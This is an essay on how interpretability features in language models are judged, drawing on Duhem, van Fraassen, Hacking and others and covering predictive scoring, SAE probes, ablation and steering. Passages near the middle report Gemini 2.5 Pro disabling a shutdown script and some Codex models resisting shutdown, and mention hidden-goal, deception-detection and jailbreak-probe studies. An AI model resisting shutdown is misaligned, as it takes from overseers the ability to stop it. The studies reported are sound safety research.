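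Judging a feature by what it predicts has some advantages. Two auditors who disagree about whether a neuron has one function or two can still agree on how well a description predicts the neuron's activity. Features that no human would have thought of can be judged by the same standard as familiar ones. And prediction is often all that people need. A company that wants to know when a chatbot is about to help with a crime can use any detector that works, even if it tracks nothing that the network represents.

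### Duhem on what theories are for

*The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, is the classic statement of this attitude. Duhem held that a physical theory is a system of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that it is an explanation. The law of refraction, for instance, replaces an endless table of how far light bends at each angle with one short formula. Similarly, one number from the sentiment unit can replace thousands of activations for sorting film reviews. A follower of Duhem could value the unit for that without asking whether the network represents sentiment.

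Duhem is better known today for arguing that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it (*Pierre Duhem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Similarly, if a forecast of a neuron's activations fails, the description may be wrong, but the model that made the forecast may also have misread the description, or the test passages may have been unusual.

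Philosophers still dispute whether Duhem was an instrumentalist, because he thought a maturing theory approaches a "natural classification", an arrangement of laws that reflects a real order among things. Physics could not prove this, but Duhem thought correctly predicting something nobody had yet seen was a good sign of it. One of his examples was Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago tested it and found the spot.

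### Van Fraassen on acceptance and belief

Older instrumentalists often held that statements about unobservable things are not literally true or false. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued instead that a statement about electrons means what it appears to mean and may well be true, but that science can achieve its aim even if it is false. Under this view, which he called constructive empiricism, science aims for theories that are empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is correct, including those that nobody ever observes. Van Fraassen counted as observable only what the unaided senses can detect.

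*Constructive Empiricism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes accepting a theory from believing it. Someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working within it, by using its terms, designing experiments around it and expecting it to cope with new results. Someone who believes the theory also thinks it is right about what can't be observed. A researcher who accepts the sentiment feature can therefore say "sentiment is high here, so the next sentence will probably be favourable" and remain agnostic about whether the network represents sentiment. This researcher makes the same forecasts as someone who believes that it does, but with less risk of being wrong.

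The position depends on a distinction between the observable and the unobservable, which many philosophers have attacked. Van Fraassen counts a distant moon as observable because someone close enough could see it, but not a cell, because a microscope only provides an image. Paul Churchland objected that this bases a principle on the accident that people can change their location but not their size. He also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. They would count viruses as observable, although a human looking through an electron microscope is in much the same situation. Van Fraassen replied that the distinction reflects the limits of human experience, not a deep division in nature, and he thought those limits should affect what people feel obliged to believe.

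### Where the line falls when every activation is on record

It is more natural to treat recorded activations, and their values along any direction, as data than as unobservable entities like electrons. The input and the weights determine every activation, and a person could calculate one with pencil and paper. Nobody has ever seen an activation, which exists physically as electric charge in a chip, but it seems too strict to count only the text on the screen as observable.

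This view leaves open whether the network uses this direction rather than a rival one, and whether the direction stands for sentiment. Someone who is agnostic about features therefore accepts the numbers themselves and is unsure only about how to divide them up.

In the rotation example, "car" and "cat" reproduce the recordings perfectly, and so do "car minus cat" and "car plus cat". Van Fraassen holds that simplicity makes a theory easier to use but not more likely to be true. An SAE is trained to find descriptions in which few features are active at once, and a constructive empiricist could accept its list of features for convenience.

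The results of interventions are also observable, so an empirically adequate account of a feature has to get them right. But van Fraassen's definition covers only events that actually happen. Someone who says that a network uses a feature usually also means that altering the feature would have changed the output on some input where nobody ever altered it. Constructive empiricism does not require belief in that further claim.

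### Whether success would otherwise be a miracle

Suppose a model describes a feature based on 30 passages, and the description predicts the feature's activations on thousands of others. A realist will say that the description must be at least partly right. Hilary Putnam made the general argument in 1975, calling realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

Van Fraassen answered with an analogy to evolution. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the survivors to succeed. Similar selection is common in interpretability. Training an SAE favours directions that help to rebuild the activations, and researchers tend to publish the clearest examples. But selection explains why surviving theories in general fit the data used to select them, not why a particular description keeps working on new text, which is the success that impresses the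 realist.

*Scientific Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also covers a more damaging objection, which concerns base rates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate descriptions are correct, and that a predictive test passes every correct one and 10% of the others. Then 10 correct and 99 incorrect descriptions pass, so a description that passes has a 9% chance of being correct. If 500 of the 1,000 were correct, the chance would be 91%. Nobody knows whether the proportion of correct descriptions is closer to 1% or 50% for features.

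Some successful theories have also turned out to be wrong about hidden things, and Larry Laudan collected many examples in 1981. Fresnel's theory, which predicted the bright spot, is a difficult case for realists because it described light as a vibration in an elastic ether that filled space, and physicists later abandoned the ether.

Realists have mostly responded by accepting less of a theory. Some accept only the parts that its predictions depended on, and others only its mathematical structure. Much of Fresnel's mathematics survived in Maxwell's theory, for example. Critics suspect that realists can identify the parts that the predictions depended on only after seeing which parts survived. Still, this approach suits features quite well. A researcher could be confident that a direction captures a stable pattern in the activations and much less confident about its label.

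### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of using an unobserved quantity that their colleagues often confused. An intervening variable only summarises relations among things that people measure. A psychologist might define a rat's hunger by a formula that combines the hours since its last meal with the weight it has lost, and use the result to predict how fast it presses a lever for food. If the formula predicts well, there is nothing else to get wrong about hunger in this sense. A psychologist who treats hunger as a hypothetical construct makes a further claim, for instance that hunger is a process in the rat's brain, and that claim could be false even if the formula predicted perfectly.

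MacCorquodale and Meehl had no objection to either, but they warned against introducing a quantity as an intervening variable and then treating it as a hypothetical construct without saying so. This mistake is very easy to make with features. The value of a direction is a weighted sum of recorded numbers, so it is an intervening variable by construction. Once somebody names it "harmful intent", readers assume that the network has a concept of harmful intent and uses it.

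### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett argued for a different middle position in "Real Patterns" (1991), which is mainly about whether beliefs are real. He held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with 9 dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the rule for the blocks and the positions of the 9 exceptions, at 10 bits each, takes about 90 bits plus the rule. If half the dots were wrong at random, there would be no pattern left.

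Dennett's other main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. To find out where it will be after 400 steps, one can apply the rule to every cell 400 times or move the glider 100 squares along the diagonal. The second method takes far less computation, but it fails if the glider hits something. The example closely resembles a neural network, because in both cases people know every low-level state and rule but still gain a great deal from a higher-level description.

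We can also use Dennett's criterion to choose between descriptions that fit the recordings equally well. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images contain a car, another 50 contain a cat, and none contains both. Describing all the images in terms of "car" and "cat" takes 100 non-zero numbers. Describing them in terms of "car minus cat" and "car plus cat" takes 200, because each image with a car or a cat has a non-zero value for both. For van Fraassen the shorter description is only more convenient, but for Dennett this kind of saving makes a pattern real. Dennett accepts that two observers may settle on different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and that no further fact determines which is correct. This fits the doubts of Williams and colleagues that there is a single right decomposition. Even if a pattern compresses the recordings, later layers may not use it.

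### How researchers score a description

OpenAI researchers introduced the standard predictive test in 2023 while studying GPT-2's neurons. Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record where the feature fires. A language model then receives some of these passages, with the activations marked, and writes a short description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of some new text. Finally, researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activations, usually by calculating their correlation.

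For example, suppose the description is "words for bad weather" and the new text is "The storm delayed our ferry again".

| Token | Forecast | Recorded activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| storm | 9 | 8 |
| delayed | 3 | 0 |
| our | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 0 | 4 |
| again | 0 | 0 |

Write p for a forecast, t for the recorded activation on the same token, and p̄ and t̄ for their averages, which are both 2 here. The correlation is

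r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²) = 48 / √(66 × 56) ≈ 0.79

A score of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation. The score of 0.79 is good, but given the miss on "ferry", the feature may really concern storms at sea. The researchers could test that description on fresh text.

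Forecasting every token is expensive. In a cheaper test called detection, the second model only judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system from the research group EleutherAI cut costs about 150-fold by using detection and open models. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage where the feature fires gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one where it doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three passages where the feature fires get ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three where it doesn't get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, then the passage where the feature fires has the higher rating in 8 of the 9 pairs, and the AUC is 0.89.

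The choice of passages matters as much as the formula. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's, using separate articles for writing and testing. The model writing a description sees weak activations as well as the strongest ones. The test includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one fires, so that "bad weather" doesn't score well just because it is closer to the truth than "cookery".

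Existing descriptions of features often predict activations poorly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), predictions from the standard labels for a set of SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of only about 0.43 with the features' actual activations. High scores can also be misleading, because features from networks with random weights can sometimes score about as well as features from trained ones.

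Some tests run in the opposite direction, from description to text. In *SAGE* (2025), a model writes sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeds if it drives the feature above half of its highest activation in the original examples. This catches descriptions that are too broad. If the feature fires only for storms but the description is "weather", sentences about sunshine will fail.

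Other tests check whether a description predicts what the feature does to the output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) amplifies a feature while the model writes, and does the same with randomly chosen features. A judge who sees only the description must pick out the texts that the described feature produced. This could catch descriptions that leave out a feature's effect, such as the one for the Llama neuron that promotes the word "John". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes descriptions that predict when a feature fires from those that predict its contribution to the output.

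### How stable the scores are

A description's score would be a poor reason to accept a feature if the score changed whenever somebody repeated the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this by varying one part of the procedure at a time. For token-by-token forecasts on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design accounted for less than 7% of the variation. Detection was the most stable of the four tests examined, though it also depended heavily on the choice of text.

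The average correlation over many features stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different bodies of text, but the scores of individual features varied a great deal. The ten best features in one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. An average may be good enough for comparing two SAEs, but anyone deciding whether to accept a particular feature needs that feature's own score, preferably from several draws.

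### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

When researchers predict activations, they are still studying the inside of the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability research should be judged mainly by what it achieves outside the network. The team gave up its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, which still seemed far out of reach, and noted that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding.

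The main argument was that researchers in this field can easily fool themselves. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs that reproduced activations more accurately. It later concluded that it had learned little from this, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. The team now recommends first choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

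Proxy tasks can test how well researchers understand a model. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. In another, researchers look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do is also evidence of understanding.

Judging explanations by what they predict sometimes makes features unnecessary. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They had predicted this successfully without needing to examine the model's activations.

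### When sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes

The team's change of direction followed some disappointing experiments with SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 on an attempt to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAE features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every activation.

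They trained probes on 4,046 prompts for the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

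An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored an AUC of 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution, where the researchers had expected it to do best.

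They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to find out whether it had lost relevant information.

| Prompts | AUC lost with the original SAE | AUC lost after further training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| New, same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction looked almost perfect for this purpose on familiar kinds of prompt. The loss from the original SAE was more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar ones, which a test on familiar data alone would not have shown.

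Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they chose the method that did best on a validation set, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

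SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but prefers a probe once researchers know what they want to detect.

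Duhem's argument applies to these failures too, since Smith and colleagues list several assumptions that could be at fault. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have missed some of the relevant directions, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as important ones. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe. The results are good evidence against using current SAEs as detectors, but much weaker evidence that the features those SAEs find are absent from the network.

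The linear probe's near-perfect score also does not show that Gemma has a feature for harmful intent, because the probe's direction may mix many concepts that happen to add up to the right answer. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the probe is an excellent intervening variable, which is enough for someone who only wants to flag dangerous prompts.

### Whether success carries over to new cases

Success on one task leaves open what to expect on the next. Smith and colleagues concede that one successful application may be a lucky choice, and that one failure may only mean the task didn't suit the method. In the shutdown experiment, for example, the clearer prompt always worked on Gemini, but when the research group Palisade tried it on other models, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

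Optimising for the task makes this worse. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically without admitting it in writing.

A realist would argue that if researchers know which variables a network really uses, they can work out where a prediction will hold and where it will fail, and that they can't do this from a summary of past data. This is the best reason to want more than prediction. But the realist has to show that the variables are the ones the network uses, and the evidence for that also comes from a limited set of inputs.

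Constructive empiricists also face this problem. Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including future ones, so anyone who accepts a theory goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that the observations so far fit "this theory is right about everything observable" and "this theory has been right up to now" equally well.

Researchers can still test whether a prediction carries over to new inputs by varying those inputs deliberately and stating beforehand where the feature should work and where it should fail. Victoria Li and colleagues did something similar when they used attention patterns in small networks to predict how the networks would classify unfamiliar strings of parentheses. Each success widens the range of inputs for which researchers can reasonably rely on the feature.

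Some critics think the emphasis on tasks will make such tests less likely. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who have to beat simple baselines will keep whatever improves the score, at the expense of understanding. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but wants them to check any insight against an objective task afterwards.

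That is a sensible compromise for choosing research projects. When we decide whether to accept a feature, though, the claim should specify the range of inputs it covers. We can trust the harmful-intent probe on Gemma 2 9B for prompts like those in its tests, which included two jailbreaks that were not in its training data. We can't infer from its score of 0.999 how well it would work on a jailbreak invented later.

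## The view that a feature should be judged by what happens when it is changed

A barometer predicts storms well because falling air pressure both moves its needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, the harmful-intent probe on Gemma 2 9B could be reading a direction that the model never uses.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, which neither inspection nor prediction can establish, researchers can change the value along the feature's direction and see whether the model behaves differently. On this view, they should accept the feature when the change has the effect their claim implies. If the direction stands for harmful intent and the model uses it to decide when to refuse, lowering the value should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising it should make the model refuse harmless ones. This also tests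 the label to some extent, because a wrong label usually implies the wrong effect.

### Hacking's electrons

Ian Hacking gave the classic argument for judging unobservable things this way, first in a 1982 paper and then in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, retells the experiment that persuaded Hacking. Physicists looking for free quarks placed an electric charge on a niobium droplet and altered the charge gradually, because a certain kind of change would be a sign of a quark. When Hacking asked a friend how the charge was altered, the friend said that they sprayed the droplet with positrons to increase the charge or with electrons to decrease it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

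He meant the electrons and positrons, not the quarks. The physicists were using electrons as tools to investigate something more doubtful, not trying to find out whether electrons exist.

Hacking's more detailed example was PEGGY II, an electron gun at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Polarised light struck a crystal of gallium arsenide, which released electrons whose spins mostly pointed the same way, and the accelerator fired these electrons at a target. Slightly more of them scattered when their spins pointed one way than the other. Physicists learned from this that weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, are not symmetrical between left and right.

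Hacking thought that using electrons in this way was better evidence than detecting them. A track in a detector may come from an electron, another particle or a fault. The designers of an electron gun have to know how electrons respond to light, electric fields and magnets, and a serious mistake about any of these will stop the gun from working. Hacking argued that physicists already rely on electrons when they design the apparatus, so they don't build it first and then infer from its success that electrons exist. He also expected PEGGY II to keep working even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of the electron.

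The resulting position, entity realism, is restrictive. Miller notes in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that it includes electrons and protons but leaves out neutrinos, bosons and black holes. Critics have objected that astronomers have good reason to believe in things nobody can manipulate, such as gravitational lenses. Sidzińska replies in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that being able to manipulate something is sufficient reason to believe in it, but not necessary. The objection matters less for neural networks, because researchers can set any activation to any value.

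Hacking's argument also has a stricter requirement that matters more here, which is that scientists use the entity to study something else. Researchers who amplify a coffee feature to see whether the model mentions coffee are still testing a hypothesis about the feature. To use it as Hacking's physicists used electrons, they would have to take the feature for granted and use it to learn something else about the model.

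### Cartwright and Woodward on causes

Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A physical law can explain a phenomenon well even if it is an idealisation and not strictly true, but a causal explanation requires the cause to be real. If someone says that waterlogged soil is killing a lemon tree and the soil turns out to be dry, the explanation fails. As Cartwright put it, "to accept the explanation is to admit the cause" (quoted in Khalili, 2023, *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*). She therefore believed in unobservable things whose causal roles experimenters can test directly.

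Christopher Hitchcock objected that people can find a causal story explanatory without believing in the cause. *Causation and Realism* (Khalili, 2024) describes his example, in which electrons that pass through two slits form a striped pattern on a screen, and the pattern disappears if someone measures which slit each electron goes through. One can explain this by saying that the measurement bounces a photon off the electron and knocks it off course, although almost every interpretation of quantum mechanics rejects that story. Mauricio Suárez replied that this is not a causal explanation, because in a causal explanation the cause itself explains the effect, not the story about it. The reply is consistent, but it means that we can't tell whether we have a causal explanation until we know that the cause is real, which only an experiment can settle.

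According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X is, roughly, a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention has to change X without affecting Y by any other route. Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't change the weather, so the reading does not cause storms. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it isn't an intervention on the reading, because it affects the weather by another route.

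The causal claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention. Khalili gives the example of the moon's gravity causing the tides. People can't change the moon's mass or its distance from the earth, but they can say clearly what would happen to the tides if either changed.

Woodward's account gives researchers a reason to distrust a messy manipulation, such as an edit that is meant to change one feature but disturbs ten others. It also requires only that a cause be a variable. An interest rate, for example, can cause a recession without being a physical object. Researchers could therefore show that a direction is a cause of the output without deciding what sort of entity it is.

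### How much theory a manipulation needs

Hacking wanted to believe in electrons without believing any full theory of them. Alan Musgrave thought this was incoherent. He said that someone who claims to believe in hobgoblins, but has no beliefs about what they are like or what they do, believes nothing.

Hacking answered that experimenters know many modest facts about how electrons behave, which he called "home truths". These include an electron's charge, mass and spin, which physicists with incompatible theories can all accept. Margaret Morrison replied that home truths are usually embedded in larger theories, so nobody can cleanly separate the two. Reiner and Pierson, in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, argue that Hacking still relies on inference to the best explanation, which he hoped to avoid. For example, someone who sees the droplet's charge fall and concludes that electrons landed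 on it has inferred the electrons because they explain the result.

Miller considers five readings of Hacking's argument. One is that physicists can't help treating electrons as real when they experiment, and so must rationally believe in electrons. Miller doubts that this should persuade anyone else, since religious people can't help treating God as real in their practice either, and this doesn't oblige others to believe in God.

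Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Hacking's physicists in that the home truths about a network are exact, because anyone can check how the activations in one layer determine those in the next. But these truths are about activations, so to steer a model with a coffee feature, a researcher must also assume that the feature is a direction, that the chosen layer is the right place to look for it, and that an SAE or some other method has found it.

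Much of this theory could be wrong without affecting the result. If researchers abandoned the idea of superposition, adding the same list of numbers to the same layer would still make the model write about coffee, just as PEGGY II would still work if quantum theory were revised. They might have to give up their description of what they had added, however.

### Why semiconductor holes are a problem for Hacking

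The objections so far suggest that Hacking's standard is too strict or depends on theory. Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, argues that it is too generous, because physicists routinely manipulate things that do not exist.

The main example comes from the invention of the transistor in 1947. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor with metal contacts. After they misplaced a contact, the device finally amplified a current substantially, but only when they applied the voltage in the opposite direction to the one they had planned. It behaved as if the contact were injecting positively charged particles instead of electrons.

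Physicists describe what happened in terms of holes, which are places where an electron is missing. When a neighbouring electron moves into the gap, it leaves a new gap behind, so the hole travels the other way, like an empty seat in a theatre row as people shuffle along. Nothing positive was moving freely through the crystal, because the positive charge belongs to its fixed atoms, whose charge the missing electron no longer balances.

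Holes are one kind of quasi-particle, a collective effect of many particles that behaves like a single one. Another is the exciton, usually described as an electron bound to a hole. Physicists can study its spectrum much as they study an atom's. Experimenters can also give some quasi-particles a chosen spin and inject them from one material into another. In Gelfert's view, quasi-particles pass every test that Hacking set for electrons, but "they ain't real", because a solid contains only electrons and atomic cores. Hacking can't reply by pointing to the theory that explains quasi-particles away, since he wanted manipulation to establish what is real without theory.

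Gelfert traces the failure to the inference from individual manipulations to a single kind of thing behind them. The police in Victorian London used the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders. If contaminated water had driven several people to commit one murder each, the name would have referred to nobody. Similarly, an experimenter may succeed many times in a row even if no single kind of thing explains all the successes.

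Many physicists would not accept that holes are unreal. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a blog post on condensed matter physics, replies to Gelfert with a comparison from the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg, who says that quasi-particles are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. A share price consists only of what many traders do, but a fall in the price can still ruin someone. Live Science's *Are quasiparticles real?* takes a middle position, that holes are real phenomena scientists can measure, although they are not elementary particles and can't exist outside a material.

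Sidzińska defends a weaker version of Hacking's claim, in which a successful manipulation shows that something real produced the effect but not exactly what it was. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis reduced deaths from childbed fever by making doctors wash "cadaveric particles" off their hands. He had no theory of infection and wrongly defined what he was removing, but it was real, and we now call it bacteria. The reply is sensible, but it gives up much of what made Hacking's slogan attractive, because readers probably expected it to show that electrons are real rather than that some unidentified thing is.

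### Whether a direction is more like an electron or a hole

A direction is more like a hole in a semiconductor than like an electron. A network consists of neurons and weights, and changing the value along a direction means changing many neurons' activations together. Someone who follows Gelfert could say that only the neurons do anything, and that "coffee feature" is a convenient name for their combined effect.

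This need not be a problem if the claim is only that the network represents and uses a variable, because a variable can be a collective property, as a share price is. It would be a problem for someone who thinks of features as the network's fundamental particles, an analogy that the word "decomposition" encourages. A single neuron is more like an electron in this respect, but we can't infer from that what the neuron represents.

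The comparison with holes makes most features seem better understood than they are. In a given semiconductor, a hole has a known charge and a definite effective mass. Physicists can derive its behaviour from that of the electrons, and they know when the description will fail. Researchers rarely know as much about a direction in a language model, whose effect may vary with the prompt, the layer and the size of the change.

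Manipulating a model's activations is also much easier than manipulating electrons. Producing a beam of polarised electrons took years of work, so success was impressive. Software can add any list of numbers to a model's activations, and almost any list will change the output if the numbers are large enough. Being able to manipulate a direction is therefore almost no evidence for a claim about it. Researchers need to predict a specific effect in advance, obtain it, and show that equally large changes in random directions don't produce it.

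### Ablation, patching and steering

The three usual ways of changing a feature differ only in the value that the researcher gives it. Let h be the list of activations and v the feature's direction, scaled to have length 1. The feature's present value s is h · v, which means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. To change the value to t, the researcher computes

h_new = h + (t − s)v

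In ablation, t is zero or the feature's average value. In patching, t is the feature's value from another run of the network. In steering, the researcher chooses t, often well above the values that occur naturally.

For example, the rotated layer has a car direction of (0.71, 0.71) and a cat direction of (−0.71, 0.71). The input has a car value of 3 and a cat value of 1, and the researcher changes only the car value.

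| Change | Car value | Cat value | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Ablation | 0 | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Patching from an input with car value 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1.41) |
| Steering up to 5 | 5 | 1 | (2.83, 4.24) |

If the researcher set the first neuron to zero instead, the activations would be (0, 2.83). The car value would fall from 3 to 2 and the cat value would rise from 1 to 2, so any change in the output could be due to either. In Woodward's terms, this would not be an intervention on the car feature. Superposition makes clean interventions harder in real networks, because changing one feature shifts the readings of others.

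Ablation tests whether the network needs the feature. If performance collapses, the feature may have been necessary, or the edit may have damaged the network in general, so researchers check that unrelated abilities are intact. Ablating the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku was convincing because it hurt the model's predictions mainly at line breaks. If ablation has no effect, another part of the network may have compensated for the loss.

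Patching uses values that the network itself produced, so it is less likely to push the activations into a range that never occurs. It also allows a more exact prediction, because the output should change as if the input had the other run's value. However, patching can still succeed for the wrong reason. Steering tests whether raising or lowering the feature is enough to cause a behaviour. Of the three methods, it is the easiest to demonstrate but also the easiest to overdo.

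### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Patching becomes a stricter test when researchers first write down the algorithm they think the network follows. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied a framework for doing this, called causal abstraction, to neural networks in 2021. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network, such as a neuron or a direction. They then make the same change to both and check whether the outputs still agree.

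Suppose that a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher thinks that it first computes S = x + y, stores S along a certain direction in a middle layer, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network correctly outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6). The test, called an interchange intervention, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the source input and record the value along the direction. If the hypothesis is correct, this value represents 4 + 5 = 9.
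2. Run the network on the base input, but stop at the middle layer and replace the value along the direction with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish the calculation.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when S is 9 and z is still 3, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the output stays at 6, the network isn't using the direction on this input. An output of 15, the sum of the source input, would suggest that the direction already carries the total of all three numbers.

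The number 12 is not the correct sum for either input. The network arrives at it only by treating x + y as 9 when it is 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require this kind of misrepresentation before they call something a representation.

One successful swap proves little, and in this case it doesn't even show which two numbers the network adds first. Every number in the source input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base input, so the swap would produce 12 whichever pair the network added first. With a source input of (4, 7, 10), each pair would produce a different output.

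| What the direction stores | Predicted output, source (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, source (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 18 |

Researchers make many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. This accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline because some swaps can succeed by chance. If a network can only answer yes or no, about half the swaps could come out right by luck. Any swap that should leave the answer unchanged will also count as a success even if the direction has no effect.

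The researcher also has to know where to look, so a later version of the method uses training to search for the direction that gives the highest accuracy. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used it to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two limits. They found that the model's behaviour fitted an algorithm that checks the price against each limit separately and then combines the results. But such a search can be too flexible, and some versions succeed even on networks with random weights.

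Causal abstraction has the great advantage of specifying the expected effect exactly. Researchers can easily check whether the output is 12, whereas a prediction that the model will talk more about coffee leaves a lot of room for generous judgement. But they can seldom write down an algorithm for what a large language model does with an idea like coffee or desperation, so most evidence about such features comes from steering.

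### Steering Claude with a bridge and with emotions

The most famous example of steering is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), for which Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. When asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

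This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, since a random direction would be unlikely to have that effect. But a feature for mentions of the bridge should make the model mention it, and few people would have predicted that the model would claim to *be* the bridge. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum also gives later layers activations that no text would produce, so the result is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

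*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a subtler example from the same study. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model briefly recommends walking. With a "transit infrastructure" feature set to five times its maximum, it recommends walking across the bridge. The effect is specific, and the answer still fits the question.

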